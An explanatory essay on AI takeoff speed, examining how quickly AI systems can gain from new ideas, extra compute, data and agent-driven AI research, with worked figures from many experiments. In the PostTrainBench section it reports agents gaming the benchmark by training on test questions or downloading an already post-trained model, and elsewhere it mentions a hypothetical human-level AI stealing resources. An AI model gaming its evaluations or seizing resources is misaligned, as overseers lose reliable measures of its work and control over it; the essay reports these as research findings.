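Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, makes some of this work very quick, though someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the paper. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI's model found its 3-SAT result on October 16 and that the Lean check was complete the next day. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that three scientists then spent ten days making the proof easier to read. OpenAI announced the result on October 26.

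Other researchers responded to the refutation quickly. Some posted simpler proofs within days, and Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) had written about it on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, by October 28. A replacement hypothesis appeared on October 27, one day after the announcement. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) then showed in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that many results that relied on the old hypothesis still hold, with slightly weaker numbers, under an assumption from 1990. *Subexponential-Time Exact-One Hitting Set* (2026) cites manuscripts from October 29 on faster algorithms for other problems.

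AI can also speed up the checking of known results. Mathematicians expected it to take years to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer could check. According to Anthropic, Claude did it in 11 days, with dozens of agents proving about 30,000 smaller theorems.

Even after an idea has been checked, its importance may go unrecognised. On November 24, OpenAI published a long paper on matrix multiplication that contained, as an intermediate step, a result about the minimum size of certain logic circuits. Researchers had sought a result of this kind since the early 1970s, but OpenAI did not announce it. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Ryan Williams and Or Zamir noticed it while reading the paper. A separate paper on the result followed on December 4. A missing idea for AI could sit unused in the same way, especially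 if AI produced thousands of ideas at once.

To find out whether a new design makes a better AI model, researchers usually have to train a model and measure it, because no tool can check such a claim the way Lean checks a mathematical proof. They can test a small version first, but an idea that helps a small model may do little for a large one, so a full test may require training a full-size model.

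### From a discovery to a working system

A correct idea may also have no immediate use. The new guarantee for 3-SAT and related problems limits the running time to at most

time = 2^(C × n × ln ln n / √(ln n))

where n is the number of variables and C is a constant, if we ignore some smaller factors. Trying every assignment takes about 2^n steps. With a million variables, ln ln n / √(ln n) is about 0.71. If C were 1, the exponent would fall by 29%, which would be a huge saving. If C were 2, the guarantee would be worse than trying every assignment.

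The size of C therefore determines whether the algorithm helps at any realistic scale. Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, calculated that with C = 2 the guarantee beats brute force only beyond about 10^32 variables. With C = 3, it does so only beyond about 10^126, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80). They also worked out the constants in OpenAI's sharpest proof for problems with at most a few conditions per variable. That proof guarantees no advantage on any problem that anyone could write down. A later version might do better, but the discovery did not make computers faster at solving 3-SAT in October.

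Faster matrix multiplication matters more directly to AI, because neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers. The usual method takes about n^3 steps to multiply two n-by-n matrices, while OpenAI's takes about n^2.25. With 10,000 rows, OpenAI's method would be a thousand times faster if both had the same overhead. If it had a million times the overhead, it would be faster only above 100 million rows. In October, thezvi reported that nobody had yet found a case where it was faster in practice. So an AI company could not have used it that week to train its next model a thousand times faster.

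The first test of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, took only days, even in 2017. *Attention Is All You Need*, which researchers at Google published that June, reports that their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight chips and beat the best earlier systems at translating English into German.

But the transformer wasn't a very big improvement over competing designs, as If Anyone Builds It notes, even though it led to qualitatively more useful AI. To find out what else it could do, developers had to build much larger models. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. ChatGPT brought the design to a mass audience in November 2022, nearly five and a half years after the original paper. This fits Christiano's pattern of a weak first version followed by a long period of improvement.

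AI researchers might now move through those steps much faster. If the steps had taken a tenth of the time, ChatGPT would have followed the transformer's publication by about six and a half months. For that to happen in a week, the whole process, including training each large model, would have had to go about 280 times as fast.

Developers could use some ideas without waiting for a new model. For example, they could start using a better scaffold on the day it passed its tests. A missing idea is therefore most likely to remove a limit within days if it can be added to a finished model. Better memory might be such an idea, since developers can store information outside the model and feed it back in. Continuous learning is less certain, because it may require changing how the model itself works.

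## What can a finished design gain within hours from training, hardware or data?

A system with a finished design may still need more training, computing power or data. Adding these can be far faster than inventing a new design, and it has produced some of the largest gains that AI has made within hours.

### From random play to champion in four hours

The clearest case is AlphaZero, a program that Google-owned DeepMind built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program was given the rules of each game and no other knowledge. Its neural network estimates how promising each move in a position is and who will win. A search procedure uses those estimates to explore continuations and choose a move. The program plays both sides, and training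 then adjusts the network so that its estimates better match the moves the search chose and the result of the game. As the network improves, so does the search, which then produces better games for training.

AlphaZero started with random moves and overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training. It overtook the best shogi program in under two. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 chess games against Stockfish and drew the rest. Earlier programs had taken about 49 years to cross the human range at chess, so AlphaZero was about 100,000 times as fast.

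AlphaZero's four hours of training required a lot of hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. A single chip would have needed more than two years to generate the games those 5,000 produced in four hours. The design also took years to develop. DeepMind published AlphaZero's ancestor AlphaGo in January 2016 and AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, in 2017. AlphaZero is a more general version of AlphaGo Zero.

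Chess also suits this kind of learning unusually well. The rules give an exact result for every game, so the program could generate all its own training data without waiting for results from the outside world.

### Better mathematics in 26 minutes

Language models can improve quickly too. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which means they gave the finished model a short round of extra training. They used only 1,000 questions, each with a worked chain of reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

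They then made the model reason longer. Whenever it was about to produce the marker that ends its reasoning, their software inserted the word "Wait" instead, which often led the model to recheck its work.

| Test | Original model | After fine-tuning | With controlled reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
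| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

AIME has only 30 problems, so the first row means that the model went from solving 8 to 15 and then 17.

Much of this came from a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which wrote the worked reasoning and solved 18 of the 30 problems itself. The researchers had it answer about 59,000 questions, then picked out 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well formatted. The model trained on those 1,000 solved 15 problems, compared with 11 for a model trained on 1,000 chosen at random. Training on all 59,000 raised the score to 16 but took 56 times as much chip time.

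Only about 54% of the solutions in the chosen set were correct, so the model probably didn't learn much new mathematics from them. Muennighoff and colleagues think it had already learned to reason from the trillions of words and word fragments it saw in pretraining, and that fine-tuning activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which includes the same experiment, also concludes that the ability was latent in the pretrained model. If so, the gain from 26 minutes of fine-tuning depended on an ability the model had developed over months of earlier training.

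### Does a steep training curve matter?

Paul Christiano's point that a training curve provides almost no evidence about takeoff speed applies directly to these examples. In a passage quoted by a reader in a comment on Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, Christiano instead asks how much better the finished system is than the one its developers could have trained six months earlier.

AlphaZero supports Christiano. In Go, it won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Under the standard rating formula, that is a lead of about 70 points. Its score against Stockfish, counting draws as half a win, is a lead of about 100 points. The human range in chess is about 2,100 points wide. So AlphaZero crossed the whole human range in an afternoon, yet finished only about a twentieth of that range above the best program that already existed. (The true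 lead may be somewhat larger, because frequent draws between strong players compress the ratings.)

The fine-tuned Qwen model fits the pattern even better. Its scores rose very steeply but ended below those of systems that other developers had already built. It beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on both mathematics tests but not on the science test. It was well behind OpenAI's full o1 (74.4% on AIME) and DeepSeek's R1 (79.8%).

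Christiano's reply depends on a predecessor of nearly the same quality. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on sudden takeoff, describes how there might not be one. It suggests that intelligence has a fairly simple, undiscovered core that is far more powerful than today's language models, and that very little research would separate an unimpressive early version from a superintelligent one. Takeoff could then be extremely sharp even without self-improvement. The essay acknowledges that this belief is unusual, and contrasts it with a forecast in which AI needs millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap. If the essay is right, the system that developers could have trained six months earlier might be nearly useless, and the training curve would be the only warning.

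The gap could also be large if a developer greatly increased the scale of training in one step. Developers have usually had good reason to build and sell intermediate systems, but they don't have to. A system that kept learning while in use would blur Christiano's distinction, because its predecessor would be the version from an hour ago. Its learning curve would then show real progress, at least until the design had no more to gain from practice.

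### More chips, more copies, longer reasoning

In Bostrom's hardware overhang, a system reaches human level on modest hardware, and its owners could then scale it up by orders of magnitude just by getting more chips. They could do this within hours if the chips already exist and are available to rent. A larger model would need a new training run, so the quick gains have to come from running the existing model more.

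One option is to run more copies. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability q, and there is a reliable way to recognise a correct answer, then

chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − q)^k

If a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 100 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of solving it at least once, and 1,000 make success nearly certain. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) describe a real example, AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests that generates many candidate programs and filters them with tests. A small version that generated a million candidates per problem outperformed a version that had taken about 100 times as much computing power to train but generated only 1,000. The extra candidates take more computing power on every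 problem, however, and they help much less where nobody can test the answers.

More chips might also make one copy think faster, but Fodor points out that many algorithms gain little from extra hardware unless someone can split them into steps that run side by side. If a fraction s of the work has to happen in sequence, then N chips speed up the whole by

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 5% of the work has to be done in sequence, 1,000 chips make the whole job just under 20 times faster, and no number of chips can make it more than 20 times faster. AlphaZero's practice games are easy to divide among chips because each game is independent, but the steps in a chain of reasoning are not, because each depends on the ones before it.

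The model could also reason for longer. In the *s1* experiment, twice blocking the model's attempt to end its reasoning raised its AIME score from 50% to 53.3%, but the gains flattened out by about the sixth time, and blocking it too often could trap the model in repetitive loops. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that longer reasoning appears to help such models mostly because cutting their reasoning short lowers their scores. Models first trained to reason longer through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, do go beyond their earlier peak, so real gains from extra reasoning time depend on prior training.

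### Would developers leave all this unused?

Fodor finds a hardware overhang implausible because it assumes that researchers would "leave money on the table". Any promising system would probably already be running on about as much hardware as its developers could get, and they would still need time on that hardware for testing and tuning. Katja Grace made a similar point in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*. If extra hardware is cheap and helpful, and can partly replace good software, she would expect a human-level project to be using a lot of it already.

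AI Impacts considers a more specific version of the overhang. Searching for a good AI design probably takes more computing power than training one, and training takes more than running the result. So by the time the search succeeds, there might be enough hardware to run a vast number of copies. AI Impacts replies, as it does about copying in general, that the copies would only replace somewhat worse software.

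Participants in the reading group offered two ways around Grace's argument. The first is that less capable systems may be unable to use the resources, as a system that can't read gains nothing from a library. But then the jump comes from learning to read, and someone has to explain why a system would learn that suddenly. The second is that a human-level system could earn or steal resources that its builders never had. The participant who suggested this thought it applied to a handful of people in a basement and not to a huge government project. That seems right, and today's leading systems come from companies with enormous computing resources. It is more realistic that a small team would publish a method that needs little computing power, and a large company would then run it on thousands of times as many chips.

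Recent practice mostly supports Fodor and Grace. An important exception is that a company may use all its chips but devote few of them to a particular stage of development. Reasoning training was such a stage when reasoning models first appeared. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* reports that OpenAI used ten times as much computing power for reasoning training on o3 as it had on o1 only four months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

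Such a stage can grow without adding much to a model's total training compute only while it is small. If it takes 1% of the total, increasing its compute tenfold raises the total by 9%, and increasing it a hundredfold roughly doubles the total. A thousandfold increase makes the total 11 times as large, so the overhang lasts for about two tenfold steps.

Companies can also move chips from one job to another. OpenAI has already put roughly 10,000 agents to work on one problem, the Navier–Stokes equations. If a company used 5% of its chips to run AI researchers and switched the other 95% to that job, it would have twenty times as many AI researchers within hours. That could matter a great deal, and Fodor's argument doesn't rule it out, since chips that serve customers are not idle. But the company could do this only once before it needed more chips, and each researcher would be no more capable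 than before.

### Reading the internet in an afternoon

In what Bostrom calls a content overhang, a system with human-level understanding and machine speed might quickly become much more capable by reading the whole internet. Grace asks why a system that could read so fast would not already have read most of the internet while it was less intelligent.

Language models do this reading during pretraining, which uses up most of this overhang before deployment. They can still gain from material newer than their training data, private records, and training material they learned poorly.

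A finished model could read new material quickly. If each copy read 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, 10,000 copies would read a trillion tokens in under three hours. But each copy can work with only a limited amount of text at once. For the model to retain the material, developers would have to train it on the text or store the text where the model could look it up. Davidson and colleagues discuss a method in which the model retrieves text similar to what it is predicting. On one test of next-word prediction, this helped as much as increasing training compute more than 43-fold, though it helped less on others.

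Some useful data does not exist yet. A reader of Fodor's essay suggested that data about a world without the AI in it might be much less useful to the AI than data from its own actions. A participant in the reading group thought that real learning comes from practice, including setbacks. Practice in a laboratory or a business means waiting for experiments to finish and customers to respond.

In programming, a model can practise much faster. In another experiment described by Davidson and colleagues, language models wrote coding puzzles and proposed solutions, a Python interpreter checked them, and the models then trained on the correct ones. This improved the smallest model more than a 22-fold increase in training compute would have, for about 0.04% of the original cost. In a related test, a small model trained on a larger model's solutions improved by 31 percentage points when the interpreter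 checked those solutions and by 14 when it didn't. A model can produce its own data quickly, as AlphaZero did, where a machine can judge the result.

### How much can a model gain without retraining?

The gains so far are on different scales, which makes them hard to compare. Davidson and colleagues put such improvements on one scale with the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with computing power C improves when developers add some technique, and a model without the technique would need computing power C′ to do equally well. Then

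compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that a technique improves a model's test score as much as using five times the training compute would. Most of the techniques reviewed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) puts the training time of a leading model at about three months. Using 0.1% of that compute would take about two hours on the same chips.

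| Technique | Gain on selected tests | Extra training, as a share of the original | Time, if the original took three months | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 | none | none | 10 times |
| Training a checker to choose among 100 solutions | over 26 | 0.05% | 1 hour | 200 times |
| Teaching the model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | over 20 | 0.1% | 2 hours | unchanged |
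| Imitating a larger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | 2 days | unchanged |
| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | 9 days | unchanged |

So a few hours of computing can improve results on a suitable test as much as a tenfold or twentyfold increase in training compute. These times exclude inventing the technique and preparing the data, which can take much longer. One method for checking each step of a mathematical solution took about 0.001% of the original training compute, or just over a minute on this scale. But people first had to label 800,000 steps of reasoning, which would take more than 1,000 hours at five seconds each.

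The estimates of these gains are also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on the papers that introduced the techniques, and their authors had reason to choose tests that made the techniques look good. Many gains are narrow; a calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. The measure can also give absurdly high values on tests where extra training barely helps. It was 1.2 million for one combination of techniques in mathematics, and the researchers themselves doubted such figures.

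A newer measurement found a similar result for a more general technique. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more pretraining OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, which reasons at length before answering. On science and mathematics tests, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to using roughly ten times as much training compute.

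For comparison, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that better algorithms cut the computing power language models need by a factor of about three to four a year. At that pace, a tenfold gain equals 20 to 25 months of progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure for 2023 to 2025. With post-training included, the computing power needed to match a level of ability that some model had already reached fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, so a tenfold gain equals seven to ten months of progress. At either pace, a technique that takes hours to apply can bring many months of progress on the tests where it works.

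A tenfold gain is still much less than a takeoff. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that a step in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 has recently required about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold gain is a third of such a step, if it applies to everything the model does.

### Do such gains repeat?

Many of these gains can be made only once. After a developer has connected a model to a search engine, connecting it again adds nothing. Taking the most common of many answers is so simple that a much better version may not exist. The strongest model can't improve by imitating a stronger one, because there isn't one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that Muennighoff's team replaced the Gemini reasoning with reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 when they made a new version of their model. The better teacher allowed another improvement,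 but only after someone had built it.

The gains from different techniques also overlap. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining techniques brings far less than the product of their separate gains, though they had too little data to measure how much less. If six techniques each brought a fivefold gain independently, together they would be worth more than 15,000 times the training compute. When AlphaCode's developers added six techniques one after another, the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Some of the additions made no clear difference, and together the six were worth about a sixfold increase in training compute.

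Developers then build successful techniques into the next model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* describes how LG trained its EXAONE 4.0 models to answer both with and without explicit reasoning, and included long tool-use tasks in their post-training. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues could count step-by-step reasoning and tool use as additions to a finished model, but a model that already has both can't gain them again. The same training may help the next model just as much, but it also helped the previous one, so the technique no longer widens the gap between them.

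On the other hand, developers keep finding new techniques, and some build on old ones. For example, checking each step of a solution, rather than only the final answer, added a further gain equivalent to an eightfold increase in training compute. Larger models often benefit more than small ones from the same technique, and some techniques work only once a model is large enough, so each new model may make new quick gains possible. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect developers in a hurry to use the fastest sources of improvement first, especially post-training, and to turn to slower ones, such as chip design, as the fast ones run out.

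To double effective compute ten times in a week, developers would need about three new tenfold gains that week. The gains would have to work together and apply to most of what the model does. Even today, developers may be able to apply each one in a few hours. Finding three that nobody has used yet, and then three more the following week, is harder and would probably require AI agents to do most of the searching.

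## What have AI agents improved in AI systems within hours or days?

In several experiments since 2025, researchers gave an AI agent one part of an AI system to improve, a way to score changes and a time limit. The agents improved training code, low-level software, scaffolds and post-training, mostly within days. The gains ranged from 1% to several times the starting score, and the largest percentage gains were often in the parts that matter least to the whole system.

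### Training code: 700 experiments in two days

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published *autoresearch*, a small program that lets a coding agent improve the training of a language model (Karpathy, 2026). The agent edits a single file, which contains the model's design and training procedure. It makes a change, trains the model for five minutes on one chip, and measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. It keeps the change if the score improves, discards it otherwise, and tries again. A person writes the agent's instructions and chooses the data and the score, which the agent may not change.

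One overnight run completed 126 experiments, totalling about ten and a half hours of training. According to VentureBeat, the model's prediction error fell by just under 3%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a two-day run on another small model, the agent tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Karpathy then applied all of them to a larger model, which cut the time needed to train it to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

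The agent's 11% gain in two days was fast compared with earlier progress on the same task. On the leaderboard for *nanochat*, Karpathy's software for training small models, training time on eight H100 chips fell from 3.04 hours on January 29 to 2.02 hours on March 4. At that pace, training speed would double about every 58 days, compared with every 12 days at the agent's pace. Ten doublings in a week would still require a pace 17 times faster than the agent's. A single two-day run also can't show whether the next two days would have brought another 11%.

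The largest gain before the agent's run came from switching datasets, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The rules of autoresearch keep experiments comparable, but they forbid changing the data, so an agent that follows them could not have found this improvement.

Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a set of methods that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years to search automatically for better model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online (Kahn, 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). He seems right that his agent is more flexible. Still, years of AutoML did not produce a takeoff, so rapid automatic tuning of small models is not enough on its own to produce one.

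Karpathy expects all the leading AI companies to do this with swarms of agents. The agents would tune small models and try the most promising ideas at larger and larger scales. He concedes that this is "a lot more complex at scale". His agent worked on 630 lines of code, and the code for training a leading model is far longer.

### How a 23% gain became a 1% gain

A kernel is a small program that performs one basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. Training a model involves running the same few kernels an enormous number of times, so companies work hard to make them fast.

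*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that does this automatically. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each new version, and the system builds on the versions that score well. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel 23% faster by finding a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications. This took days of automated experiments, while experts would have needed weeks. The faster kernel shortened the training of Gemini models by 1%.

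We can work out why the second figure is so much smaller. Suppose the kernel takes up a fraction f of the training time, and AlphaEvolve makes it s times as fast. If the whole run used to take 1 unit of time, then

new training time = (1 − f) + f/s

With a speedup of s = 1.23, the kernel takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its former time, a saving of 18.7%. If that saving equals 1% of the whole run's time, the kernel's original share of the run, f, must be 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. The other 94.7% of the run takes as long as before.

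The same formula gives the effect of larger gains. The last column assumes a training run of 90 days:

| Speed of the kernel | Training time saved | Saving on a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.23 times as fast | 1.0% | 22 hours |
| Twice as fast | 2.7% | 2.4 days |
| 10 times as fast | 4.8% | 4.3 days |
| Infinitely fast | 5.3% | 4.8 days |

So even a perfect kernel would have saved less than five days. AlphaEvolve would need 69 savings of 1% each to halve the training time, and most would have to come from other parts of the run. Many agents could look for these savings at once, so finding them all needn't take 69 times as long as finding one. But the gains get harder to find once the agents have improved the kernels that take the most time.

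A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to a company that spends heavily on training, but it is very different from a 23% improvement in AI. AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, a kernel that many language models use, by up to 32.5%, and that isn't a 32.5% improvement in AI either.

### An agent that rewrote its own scaffold

Karpathy's agent worked on a different model from the one that powered it. The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to self-improvement because its agents edit their own code. It began with a deliberately simple coding agent. This agent consisted of an already trained language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

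In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. The chosen agent studies records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version then attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a much better one.

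After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and had begun making several attempts and choosing the best one.

The scaffold was clearly the limiting part at the start. When Zhang and colleagues put a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, into the original scaffold, it solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks, about the same as the older model. In the evolved scaffold, it solved 59.5%.

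This experiment also offers some direct evidence of feedback. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, and gains came early but quickly tapered off. Progress lasted longer when improved agents took over making the changes.

But the researchers started with an agent that performed well below the best that people had already built. The best evolved agent roughly matched the best open-source scaffold that they could check and fell short of the best private ones, so some of the 30-point gain was catching up with existing work. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run. They didn't let the system change its method of choosing which agents to develop, or its language model, which limited what any scaffold could do.

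Even these rounds were not very quick. The system produced eighty new agents in two weeks, or about one every four hours. It worked on two at a time, so each took about eight hours.

### Ten hours of post-training

Changing the model itself takes more computing than changing its scaffold. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a pretrained model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and ten hours on one H100 chip to improve the model's score on a test. The agents had internet access but no starter code, data or human help. They had to find or make the training data, choose a method and run the training.

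Training can take up most of an agent's time. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a 4-billion-parameter model at writing short programs. Its first training job, on about 203,000 examples, timed out after nearly six hours, when it was 38% complete. With under four hours left, Opus cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the model's score rose from zero to 28.7%. A last attempt with 30,000 examples raised it to 37.3%. The score was still rising when time ran out. The agent's own work cost only $4.62.

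Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, raised the average score of four small models on seven tests from 7.5% to 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of those models scored 51.1%. Much of the agents' gain probably came from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The original models averaged 18.1% without any training when Rank and colleagues put a few examples in the prompt.

Agents did much better on some narrow goals. One of them trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, whose team had many other abilities to consider while the agent had only one test to improve on. But it shows how much a small model can improve at a single skill in ten hours.

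Later agents have closed more of the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, one of the four models, from 4.5% to 36.5%. The developer's version scored 44.8%, so the agent closed 79% of the gap for this model, while Opus 4.6 had closed 36% across all four. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that also raised scores by organising the agent's work better, including one that keeps a tree of different attempts to prepare data and a shared memory of what worked. Both kinds of progress came from people building better agents over several months, not from the small models that the agents trained.

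Some of the agents also cheated by training on the test questions or downloading a model that someone else had already post-trained. A judge model checked for this, and any run it caught received the untrained model's score. A very fast gain on an automatic test is not credible without this kind of check.

### Reducing misbehaviour in small and large models

Agents can also use post-training to change how a model behaves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. The misbehaviour included deception, made-up facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

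The agents first surveyed the research literature. Each one then proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the others. They repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. The winning method was typically the best of about 150, which together took roughly 75 chip-hours of training. People chose the problems and tests, and set rules such as a ban on copying answers from a stronger model.

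All ten problems became less severe, and the gains carried over to a test the agents never saw. But the problems were still far from solved. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23% and 29% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one.

On the seven problems for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea but no chance to test and revise it, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The best of 150 noisy scores will also look somewhat better than it is.

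Two follow-up experiments used much larger models. In the first, teams of 12 agents spent a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and reduced all ten problems together. In the second, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best one brought the early version to 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training.

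This is the best evidence here that agents can make quick changes to a large, commercially important model. The changes took only about 2,400 training examples. But the agents were supposed to change the model's behaviour while leaving its abilities much as they were. The experiment also measured only the ten problems that Sonnet was trying to fix, so the released model may be better aligned in ways the audit missed.

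### How well do agents choose experiments?

Choosing good experiments saves time when each one uses expensive chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. The model under test decided what to try and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming every time. The eight tasks included choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip and had to finish within five days.

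Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with 24 human experts, using the best human attempt at each task. Their main measure is

compute multiplier = chip time the expert needs for a given score / chip time the model needs for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a wide 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. At 2.3, it would need about 17 chip-hours to match a result that took the best expert 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

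The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, as models have become much quicker at reaching a good result. Their best results have improved much more slowly. Measured against the experts' results, the best score a model reaches within the full 40 hours has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both figures matter to whether rapid gains could continue for long.

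Many attempts also stopped improving before their time was up. Only 43% of attempts by Claude Fable 5.1 improved in the last ten hours of chip time, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in the experiments, using an AI classifier to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Most submissions used standard methods or combined known ones, and none contained a newly invented component. The classifier also found none in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. None of the human experts' submissions contained an invention either, so the result may not reflect a weakness of AI. Forty hours on one chip may be a poor setting for inventing things, or these tasks may reward careful combinations of known methods.

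Extra thinking might provide another quick gain. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38 and its cost rose by 53%. The efficiency gain would equal about six weeks of recent progress, but the true effect could be zero.

### Do these gains feed back into the agents?

In most of these experiments, the agent that did the work was no better at the end than at the beginning:

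| Experiment | Part improved | Length of run | Did the agent itself improve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Training code of a small model | 2 days | No |
| AlphaEvolve | One kernel used to train Gemini | Days | Not during the run |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own scaffold | About 2 weeks | Yes, but its language model stayed the same |
| PostTrainBench | Post-training of small models | 10 hours | No |
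| Automated alignment researchers | Behaviour of small models | Up to 48 hours | No |
| Sonnet 5 on Opus 4.8 | Behaviour of a large model | About 60 hours | No |

These results therefore don't complete the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. A frontier agent can triple a small model's average score in ten hours, but the small model is still far too weak to do the agent's job. AlphaEvolve comes closer, since it runs on Gemini models and its kernel helps train Gemini, but the kernel cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord counts Karpathy's experiment among the "minor examples" of partly automated AI research, which seems about right for most of this list.

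Fast scoring helped in almost every case. Karpathy's agent could judge a change after five minutes of training, and scoring a TasteVal submission typically took less than ten minutes. If each of Karpathy's 700 experiments had taken a day, running them one after another would have taken almost two years. Chen and colleagues expect serious alignment failures to be similarly slow to test for, because some may appear only after a model has been working for days.

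Agents also do worse without a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in a version of four TasteVal tasks, the compute multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, a choice only expert opinion could settle. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

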